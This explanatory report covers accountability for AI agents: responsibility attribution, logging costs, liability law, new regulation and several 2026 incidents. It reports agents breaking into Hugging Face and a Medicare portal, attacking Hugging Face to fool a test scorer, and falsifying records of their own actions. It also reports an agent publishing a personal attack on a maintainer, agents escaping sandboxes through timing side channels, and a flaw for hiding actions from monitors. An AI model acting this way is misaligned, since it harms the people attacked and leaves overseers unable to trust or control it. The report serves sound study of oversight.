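Here ω is the harm, τ is the actual sequence of events, and τ₋ₚ is the same sequence with party p's relevant decisions neutralised. In the bicycle case, suppose the chance of a wrongful refusal was 80 per cent. If a clerk had checked refusals, it would have been 20 per cent, so the insurer's decision to do without a clerk contributed 0.6. If the vendor's agent had double-checked report numbers, it would have been 50 per cent, so the vendor contributed 0.3.

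A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution to the harm if it could reasonably have foreseen that harm, and zero otherwise. Foreseeability depends on what a well-informed party in that role should have anticipated, so a company can't escape responsibility by avoiding safety tests. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance by setting standards or monitoring the system.

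This makes the insurer twice as responsible as the vendor, but it does not determine how much responsibility each bears. The insurer could have two-thirds and the vendor one-third, or they could have 40 and 20 per cent, with the other 40 per cent left to institutions, because Hu and colleagues define the institutional share as whatever remains. They acknowledge that nobody can observe the probabilities directly, and suggest estimating them by replaying events with one component changed. This requires someone to have kept the original model, instructions and data.

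In preliminary experiments, the researchers trained monitors to predict from the early part of an agent's run whether it would fail. On web-browsing tasks, the monitor associated a misdirected search about a quarter of the way through with a 51 per cent risk of failure. The researchers attributed this warning sign to the search tool's developer for not setting proper limits. Such warnings could help people stop an agent in time, but a sign that often precedes failure may not cause it. The researchers also chose which party to connect with each sign, so the experiments do not show that provenance can settle a dispute between companies.

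### What the records cost

Hu and colleagues consider the objection that recording provenance slows deployment and favours companies that can afford it. They reply that lack of trust limits the use of agents more than lack of capability does, and that records build trust. If so, records and capability would be complements. However, their evidence comes from business surveys and research on driverless cars, and they did not test whether better provenance leads people to give agents more work.

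Checking and recording an agent's actions can add very little delay. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It checks each action, can hold it for human approval, and signs a record of it. Over 1,000 actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. For a task of 200 actions, the checks would add about two seconds, compared with about half an hour for human approval. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless actions, which would mean two or three false alarms in a task of that length.

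Aegis recorded which agent took an action, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. The 8.3 milliseconds therefore exclude the time needed to link records across companies, the step where the bicycle claim went wrong.

Text also needs little storage. At about four characters per token, a transcript of five million tokens is roughly 20 megabytes, so a thousand of them would fit on a phone. Keeping the documents that agents read, and old models for replaying events, takes much more space.

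*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts, who concluded that the logs that make a system accountable can also become a form of surveillance. A medical agent that could make a fatal mistake needs an audit trail, but the trail may contain intimate details about patients. The experts suggested giving different readers access to different layers of the log, disclosing only the relevant parts, and keeping routine data for less time than evidence of an incident. The bicycle owner's ombudsman, for example, could see the number the agent searched for without seeing her other claims. These are directions for research, and the workshop did not measure how much privacy or evidence each would preserve.

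Each company may also treat its instructions and logs as trade secrets. Jenkins and colleagues note that a person supervising an agent may see only its final output while another company controls the logs of what went wrong. The insurer would do better to negotiate access in its contract with the vendor than to ask after a customer complains.

### OpenClaw and constitutive unaccountability

In February 2026, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system for agents that work with little supervision. It had GitHub and X accounts and a personal blog, all under an identity that passed for human. Nobody could identify its operator for over a week.

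Nguyen and colleagues use this case to illustrate "constitutive unaccountability", their term for arrangements of people, systems and institutions in which nobody can fill the role of the actor who answers for what happens. No effort can produce accountability while such an arrangement lasts. They developed the idea from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI professionals, originally conducted for a broader project. From these sources they derived 20 conditions and wrote a question to detect each. They answered the questions for OpenClaw using its documentation, the maintainer's account of the attack, and an independent security analysis.

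| What the questions ask | Questions | Conditions found |
|---|---|---|
| Is responsibility clear within organisations, between them, along chains of models or agents, and for powerful companies? | 4 | 4 |
| Can anyone sanction the actor, and has anyone examined the assumption that AI cannot be sanctioned? | 3 | 3 |
| Are the laws clear, and do developers engage with the standards? | 2 | 2 |
| Can people explain an output and trace a harm to its source? | 2 | 2 |
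| Can the AI system understand and learn from consequences? | 1 | 1 |
| Can oversight match the system's speed and survive changes to it? | 2 | 2 |
| Do people avoid shifting blame, deferring to the system, mistaking it for a person, or holding responsibility without authority? | 4 | 3 |
| Do people avoid the excuse that the system is too complex to govern? | 1 | 0 |
| Does accountability survive pressure for profit? | 1 | 0 |

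The total of 17 out of 20 is less alarming than it looks, partly because some of the conditions hold for any current AI system, such as not being a natural person and being unable to experience punishment. The study also examined only OpenClaw, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that its unusual autonomy may partly explain the high total. However, they used only public sources, so the three conditions they did not detect may still be present.

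Better records could have helped identify the missing operator. If GitHub had required every agent's account to carry a token signed by a verified operator, the maintainer could have complained to a person the same day. GitHub could have kept the operator's name confidential until someone had a valid complaint. OpenClaw agents can rewrite their own instruction files, so a dated copy of each version would have shown what the instructions were when the agent published the attack, and who or what had changed them.

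Nguyen and colleagues claim that no effort within the old arrangement can succeed. They could defend this by saying that a signed token creates a new arrangement, but if every successful effort counts as changing the arrangement, their claim is true almost by definition. They also say that people could fix most of the conditions by changing rules, liability or commercial incentives. The conditions they consider unfixable concern the AI system's inability to feel punishment or remorse, and these do not prevent accountability in Bovens's sense, where the actor is a person or an organisation.

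Their argument is stronger as a warning against relying on records alone. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, so even if people identified the agent's operator and every developer, they might find that none of them had accepted a duty to answer for its actions. The agent also published its attack before anyone could have intervened. Records would help a forum find the operator, but someone would still have to give the forum power over that person.

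### What investigators rebuilt after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing a group of its agents on cybersecurity tasks, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), shows how much investigators can learn from a very large set of records.

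They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had left on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. From these they established that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They also worked out which agent started the board and how the work spread from day to day. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

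The investigators could even follow delegation between agents. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

To check how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the records covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. If each handoff had a 90 per cent chance of being recorded and the gaps were independent, only about 35 per cent of chains with ten handoffs would be complete. The true share was probably higher, because some transcripts ended early and the handoffs missing from them would be clustered.

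Other parts of the record were missing or unreliable:

- The transcripts did not give the time of each action. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.
- Some agents communicated through other channels, which the main set of messages did not cover.
- In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. The cases that the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out that agents had also deleted or altered records successfully.
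- Many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators could not determine why.

Reading the records was a bigger problem than storing them. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that took the investigators a while to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it read. Wijk called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong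 reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change. A company that keeps complete logs may therefore also need a way to analyze them that its agents cannot influence.

The investigators' private report, for readers whom OpenAI trusted, contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version and removed some figures and details of how it had trained the main model, citing intellectual property. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, these cuts left out nothing important to their conclusions.

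Even those readers could not fully explain why the agents behaved as they did. The report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, and one forum user objected that the investigators had no access to the model responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough inquiry would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents.

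The records also did not help Hugging Face during the attack. The agents broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

The agents' transcripts also contain little information about the people responsible for them. OpenAI paused some tests in early July after the agents' heavy use of an internal service caused an outage, and it approved a restart on 7 July. To judge that decision, a forum would need to know who approved the restart, what they knew about the earlier activity, and why they thought it was safe to continue. The terms OpenAI set for the investigation excluded its own handling of the incident, so a forum would need the power to demand those answers.

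## Legal and institutional duties to answer for a system

Laws and courts can give a forum the power to demand answers. They also affect design before anything goes wrong, because a company that must pay for its system's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. This incentive is strongest when liability falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and weakens when injured people can't prove a case or don't think it is worth bringing. Regulators can fill some of the gap, but several rules for leading AI developers are new or are not binding until 2027. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, no rule required the company to tell the government promptly, and the company took almost three months to do so.

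### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (OpenAI, 2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Four parties could have done something to prevent this, so each can blame the other three. The developer could have trained the model to follow its user's goals more reliably, and the deployer could have stopped the agent from acting without approval. The user could have kept control of the spending, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the purchase.

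Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, so that someone has a reason to prevent it. They suggest agreeing on basic precautions for developers, deployers and users, then checking who failed to take them. They do not choose between liability rules, and they expect the division of responsibility to vary with the use. If a hospital uses an agent for diagnosis, more responsibility may fall on the doctor, whereas for a consumer app more may fall on the deployer.

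Suppose the shopping agent handles a million orders a year and makes this mistake 100 times, at £1,000 a ticket. Without precautions, the losses come to £100,000 a year. The costs in this table are invented.

| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Mistakes prevented | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to follow instructions more reliably | £150,000 | 80 | £80,000 |
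| Deployer | Ask the user to approve any purchase above £200 | £20,000 | 70 | £70,000 |
| User | Check every order the same day | £200,000 | 90 | £90,000 |
| Airline | Require a person to confirm each booking | £120,000 | 80 | £80,000 |

Only the approval step saves more than it costs. The step costs £20,000 and the 30 mistakes that still get through cost £30,000, which reduces the total cost from £100,000 to £50,000. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called a party in the deployer's position the "cheapest cost avoider", and a good liability rule gives that party a reason to act.

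Under negligence, a party pays for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a comparison:

B < P × L

A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the size of the harm multiplied by the amount by which the precaution lowers its probability. The approval step costs 2p per order and prevents losses of 7p per order, so a deployer that omits it is negligent. Better training would cost the developer 15p per order and save 8p, so the developer is not negligent for omitting it.

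Product liability concerns the product rather than how carefully the company behaved. In design defect cases, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. An agent that asks before large purchases would be such an alternative. Courts weigh much the same costs and benefits as they do for negligence, so the result here is the same. However, the user does not have to find out who at the company decided what.

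Under strict liability, even the most careful deployer pays for every mistake. The next table compares the liability rules, assuming that every harmed user files a claim and that courts get the facts right.

| Rule | Deployer's yearly cost without the approval step | Deployer's yearly cost with it | Who bears the remaining £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | £0 | £20,000 | Users |
| Negligence | £70,000 | £20,000 | Users |
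| Product liability for a defective design | £70,000 | £20,000 | Users |
| Strict liability | £100,000 | £50,000 | Deployer |

All three forms of liability give the deployer a reason to add the approval step. Strict liability also gives it a reason to look for further improvements. If a spending limit that costs £10,000 would prevent 15 of the remaining 30 mistakes, a strictly liable deployer would save £5,000 by adding it. A deployer liable only for negligence would save nothing unless courts knew about such limits and expected deployers to use them.

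Strict liability can also keep a useful agent off the market. If the deployer earns £40,000 a year before these costs, it keeps £20,000 under negligence but loses £10,000 under strict liability. It could charge 3p more per order, which users might accept because they would get their money back after a mistake. They would have less reason to accept a higher price if the agent mostly harmed strangers, and the deployer might then withdraw it. That would be the right result if the agent did more harm to strangers than it was worth to its users.

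The law could instead make the developer strictly liable. The developer would rather pay the £100,000 than spend £150,000 on training that prevents £80,000 of it. But it could write the approval step into its contracts with deployers and offer to share the cost. The law's choice of company therefore matters less when companies can bargain easily, and more when the chosen company has too little money to pay, which is one reason some scholars want mandatory insurance for agents.

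All of these incentives weaken if few people claim. If only one user in five claims the £1,000, a negligent deployer pays £14,000 a year, which is less than the £20,000 it would spend on the approval step. Claims can also be hard to prove. *When AI goes rogue*, by the UK law firm BTO, points out that tracing responsibility through the many companies behind an agent can take a detailed investigation. A user who alleges negligence would need logs that the deployer holds. Under strict liability, the user would mainly have to show that the agent bought the ticket.

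The user in the example might not succeed under any of these rules. The mistake cost money but injured nobody and damaged no property, and courts in many countries restrict negligence and product-liability claims for purely financial loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data rather than purely financial loss. A claim in contract or under consumer law might have a better chance.

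### Two cases about chatbots

A small Canadian case shows how a tribunal can hold a deployer to account without examining its model. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website said customers could not claim the reduction after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

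In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a recognised exception to the limits on claims for financial loss, over inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded about C$812, including interest and fees.

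The ruling puts the cost on a party that could have prevented the mistake cheaply, for example by having the chatbot quote the fare policy. But it does not bind other courts, and the sum was too small to make an airline redesign anything. A company would have more reason to act if it expected many similar claims or bad publicity.

After her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. These included product-liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than about the ideas the chatbots expressed. The judge was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech.

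The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective. Lawyers can still cite the 2025 order as an example of a judge treating an app's features as a product, but it does not bind other courts. Because of the settlement, the company never had to explain its design choices at a trial, so in Bovens's terms it faced a consequence without a forum passing judgement.

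In November 2025, while the lawsuit was pending, Character.AI limited what its product could do for users under 18 by stopping them from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuit may have contributed to this decision, but the company was also under pressure from regulators and the press, so nobody can attribute the change to liability alone.

### How developers design when they expect to answer

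Companies respond to liability through the people who build their systems. *How AI Developers' Perceived Accountability Shapes Their AI Design Decisions* (Bartsch and Schmidt, 2023) reports a survey of 132 participants about design decisions in a hypothetical scenario. Developers who felt accountable tended to choose systems that were less autonomous, easier to understand, and able to learn more once deployed.

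The first two choices make a system easier to stop and explain, though they may reduce its capability. The preference for learning is harder to interpret. Developers who expect to answer for a system may want it to be able to correct its mistakes after release, but learning in use also made Matthias's lift unpredictable to its manufacturer. Their preference might therefore make the system harder to answer for in this respect.

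Bartsch and Schmidt report associations, so their results do not establish that making developers accountable would change what they build. Their analysis suggests that how much freedom developers feel they have in their jobs partly mediates the association. The participants also described what they would choose in a scenario where a less autonomous design had no drawbacks for them, and a team with a deadline and a competitor might choose differently.

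A duty to answer may also determine which work a company hands to outside agents. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, propose that the choice depends on how much it costs to check an output and how easily a contract can transfer responsibility for it. An insurer could buy software from another company to read claim forms, because a clerk can check the results quickly and the supplier can agree to pay for errors. The insurer would keep control of decisions to refuse claims, because these are harder to check and customers will hold it responsible whoever makes them.

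On this theory, accountability limits how much of the work outside agents can take over, even when they are technically capable. It also gives an insurer with good review and sign-off procedures something to sell that a rival with an equally capable model lacks. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate the theory with examples from law, auditing and medicine but have not tested it.

A manager at an insurer might type a rule into an agent's instructions, such as "send theft claims above £300 to a clerk". Because the rule is outside the insurer's normal systems, it may have no owner, no earlier versions on file and no tests. Hydari and Muzaffar call the work of finding and checking such rules later "rule debt". The insurer remains responsible for the decisions in the meantime.

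### What current rules demand

Courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm and brought a claim. Regulators can require developers to explain themselves earlier, and can act when no single person has lost enough to sue. The main rules for developers of the most capable models differ in their requirements and in the consequences of ignoring them.

| Rule | Main demands | When it binds |
|---|---|---|
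| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, with until August 2027 for older models; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
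| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits | From the start of 2027 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Never; six companies signed it voluntarily in September 2026 |

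The EU has the strongest powers of these. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a developer to change, restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

New York's fines are much smaller. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to large frontier developers, defined as companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.01 per cent of that revenue. A fine of that size is unlikely to change a design by itself, although the publicity might.

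The records that New York requires from large AI developers may matter more than its fines. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and explain any material change within 30 days. If it removes sensitive details from the public version, it must keep the full version for five years. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The framework gives the Attorney General written commitments to compare with what the company did. But according to National Law Review, the law gives private parties no right to sue over violations, so an injured person has to rely on the state or on other laws.

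The Act also has a narrow focus. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harms in the cheesecake and Air Canada cases fall far below these thresholds. Ordinary liability law and rules for high-stakes AI therefore deal with largely separate harms.

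The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes Illinois's independent audits of safety compliance as an external check that the other state laws lack. Unlike New York's deadlines, an audit might reveal that a company had stopped following its framework even if the company never reported an incident. The audits' usefulness will depend on what the auditors can examine. New York is setting up a publicly backed research centre to evaluate advanced systems and help review the frameworks that companies submit.

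The White House Accord includes an outside auditor, but the Associated Press reported at the signing that companies would be policing themselves. The Accord could still create some accountability if the auditor can question a company and publish a judgement. A company that breaks its promise faces embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no legal penalty.

States have continued to prepare since October 2026. New York has opened its registration portal, and on 17 November its Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI law. Neither National Law Review nor The Paypers gives a figure for the cost of complying. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, so their effect on releases could not yet be seen. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company gave its own test results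 as the reason.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government released in November.

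OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by email that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the direct effects as minor.

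TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of the break-in to 11 August and its email to 10 September. The 84 days usually cited between the break-in and the email therefore include 54 days before the company learned what its agent had done and 30 days when it knew but did not tell the government. Counting both events in Australian time gives a total of 83 days. A 72-hour reporting rule could have cut 27 days from the delay, but only better monitoring or an earlier review of the company's records could have shortened the first 54.

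Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell the government. New York's law might not have helped even if it had been in force. A break-in that injured nobody may not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident, and developers report to the state, not to the organisation whose website their agent entered.

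The government was also responsible for part of the delay. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, and Services Australia did not notice it until the following afternoon. A faster report would have helped much less without someone ready to read it. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in. An attacker who found the same weakness could have used it throughout that time. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September.

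The clearest instance of the accountability relation in the affair came on 6 October, when Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but that he now thought it better to share partial information early. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he also said that staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter and so had written to technical contacts.

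The committee's power had limits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon also agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email, so the committee's chance to question the company depended on OpenAI's choice to report itself.

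OpenAI promised to notify affected organisations immediately and began monitoring its models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. KBC reports that these changes enabled OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to a later break-in within 48 hours. One fast report is limited evidence, but it suggests that monitoring can shorten the time before a company discovers a break-in, which a reporting deadline does not cover.

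These changes use resources that could have gone into capability. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors. Two days of review would cost as much as New York's maximum fine for a first violation. Kwon also told the committee that work on making models behave as intended now used a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power, a substantial increase. Neither figure measures the cost of complying with a law, and the company might have cut other spending instead of slowing its research.

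The legal consequences were slight. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) describes calls to prosecute OpenAI. But HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which the news aggregator compiled partly with AI, says that the federal police had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. A prosecution could also be difficult because computer-crime laws generally require that a person intended or knew about the unauthorised access, and OpenAI called the break-in unintentional.

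The Australian government has proposed an offence that would avoid this difficulty. On 10 November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one option, a crime of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if a model it developed did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This resembles negligence with a criminal penalty, and prosecutors would not need to prove that anybody knew what the agent was doing. They would still need to show which steps were reasonable, so the agreed precautions that Shavit and colleagues wanted would help.

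The government also plans a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. Some details remain unsettled. Albanese announced that companies would have to report incidents, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) asks the government only to "consider" making reporting mandatory.

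Penalties could discourage reporting if the government sets them badly. Suppose a company that reports a break-in pays A$10 million, while one that hides it pays A$50 million if anyone finds out. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, hiding the break-in costs A$5 million on average, half as much as reporting it. If a prompt report reduces the penalty to A$2 million, reporting becomes cheaper. HeadTopics says the government is expected to give some protection to companies that report in time. That protection would not make a company look for break-ins, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to monitor.

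The forum will need expertise as well as legal power. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate serious incidents. The government has also given the public little chance to judge its conduct. Services Australia, which had missed the email for more than a day, helped carry out the review. The government published the review's recommendations but not the findings behind them.

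## Arguments for putting capability or accountability first

Courts and regulators can make companies answer for AI systems, but people disagree about how long to hold back a capable system while accountability is worked out. Some would build capability first and deal with accountability as problems appear, while others would keep a system out of use until somebody can answer for what it does. Both sides have good arguments, but most apply only to some systems, and the size of the harm a system could do usually matters more than the length of the delay. Developers who wait may fall behind competitors, but the two leading developers both held back models or training in 2026, mostly for weeks at a time.

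### Arguments for capability first

One argument for building capability first is that capable AI could save lives, and people who die while developers build accountability features can't benefit later. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, takes this argument seriously in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. But he still wants developers to slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

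The argument for putting capability first depends on developers reaching the benefits sooner if they leave accountability until later, which isn't always true. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get onto the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Earlier work on containment might have prevented the stoppage. The argument is strongest where the benefits are large and someone is already accountable for the result, as a doctor is when a model helps her notice tumours.

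Another argument for putting capability first is that a country or company should not wait to add accountability features, because its rivals will not stop while it does. People who make this argument believe that whoever builds the most capable AI first gains a lasting advantage, and that it would be worse for a rival to win. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump gave a short version of the argument in September 2026, when he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation to keep the US ahead.

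Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but a country that aims to stay ahead can delay development for as long as its lead lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of a few weeks fits within that lead, but Amodei also hopes that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, which is longer than the lead. He therefore needs either China's cooperation or a longer lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

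The rivalry argument also assumes that a more capable system gives an advantage to the country that builds it. That depends on whether the builder can control the system. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face, another American company.

Pope Leo XIV objects to the very idea of a race. His May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, calls for people to "disarm AI" by freeing it from a mentality of armed competition and from military and economic interests, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026). A moral appeal gives a government no guidance on what to do if its rival ignores it, but Leo also asks for stricter international regulation, which could give each side some assurance that the other is waiting too.

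People who favour capability also argue that early rules tend to be bad, because lawmakers need to know how systems fail and early systems don't show this. Since laws are hard to change, they think lawmakers should wait until they understand the technology better. Amodei applies similar reasoning to research. He thinks the pause that some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying the risks of such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

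This argument weakens as systems improve. Amodei now thinks that current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and he supports legislation. Waiting is also risky because institutions move slowly, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If lawmakers start only when they understand today's models, their rules may arrive after developers have moved on to newer ones.

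Many accountability duties also require little knowledge of how a model works. An insurer can keep records, name a manager and report accidents whichever model it uses. The worry about making rules early is more convincing for rules with technical thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers developers partly based on how much computing power they use for training, which may become a poor guide to what a model can do.

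Another argument for putting capability first is that better systems make better safeguards, because they can find faults and notice misbehaviour that people miss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. Anthropic's automated check had far better results than human approval, which supports his view.

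More support came from a test during OpenAI's September pause, when the company told teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes agents that passed information between isolated environments through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory, with no network connection or shared files. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses, and it now trains its most advanced models without internet access.

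The same skills would help an agent to escape without being asked. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. More capable models can therefore improve both defence and evasion. Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it.

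A developer can still get much of the benefit by using a new model for defence first. Anthropic has adopted a small version of this. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, but can use it for safety and security work immediately. The better-safeguards argument supports this order of work more than it supports putting capability first.

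### Arguments for accountability first

Some harm can't be undone. An ombudsman can make an insurer reopen a claim, but no forum can reverse a death, and a company may be unable to pay for a very large loss. If a system could cause such harm, answering for it afterwards is not enough, so the system must not be used until people can explain it and stop it. The case against full autonomy rests partly on a similar worry about losing control.

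Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet through hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control over the future.

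The best reply is that delay also causes irreversible losses, including the deaths of patients who might have been cured. But a two-month delay loses roughly what the system would have achieved in two months, whereas the harm from losing control might have no such limit. The weight of this argument depends on how likely the disaster is, and Amodei's forecast is an informed worry that no published calculation supports. The argument gives little reason to hold back an insurance agent that can pay out at most £500.

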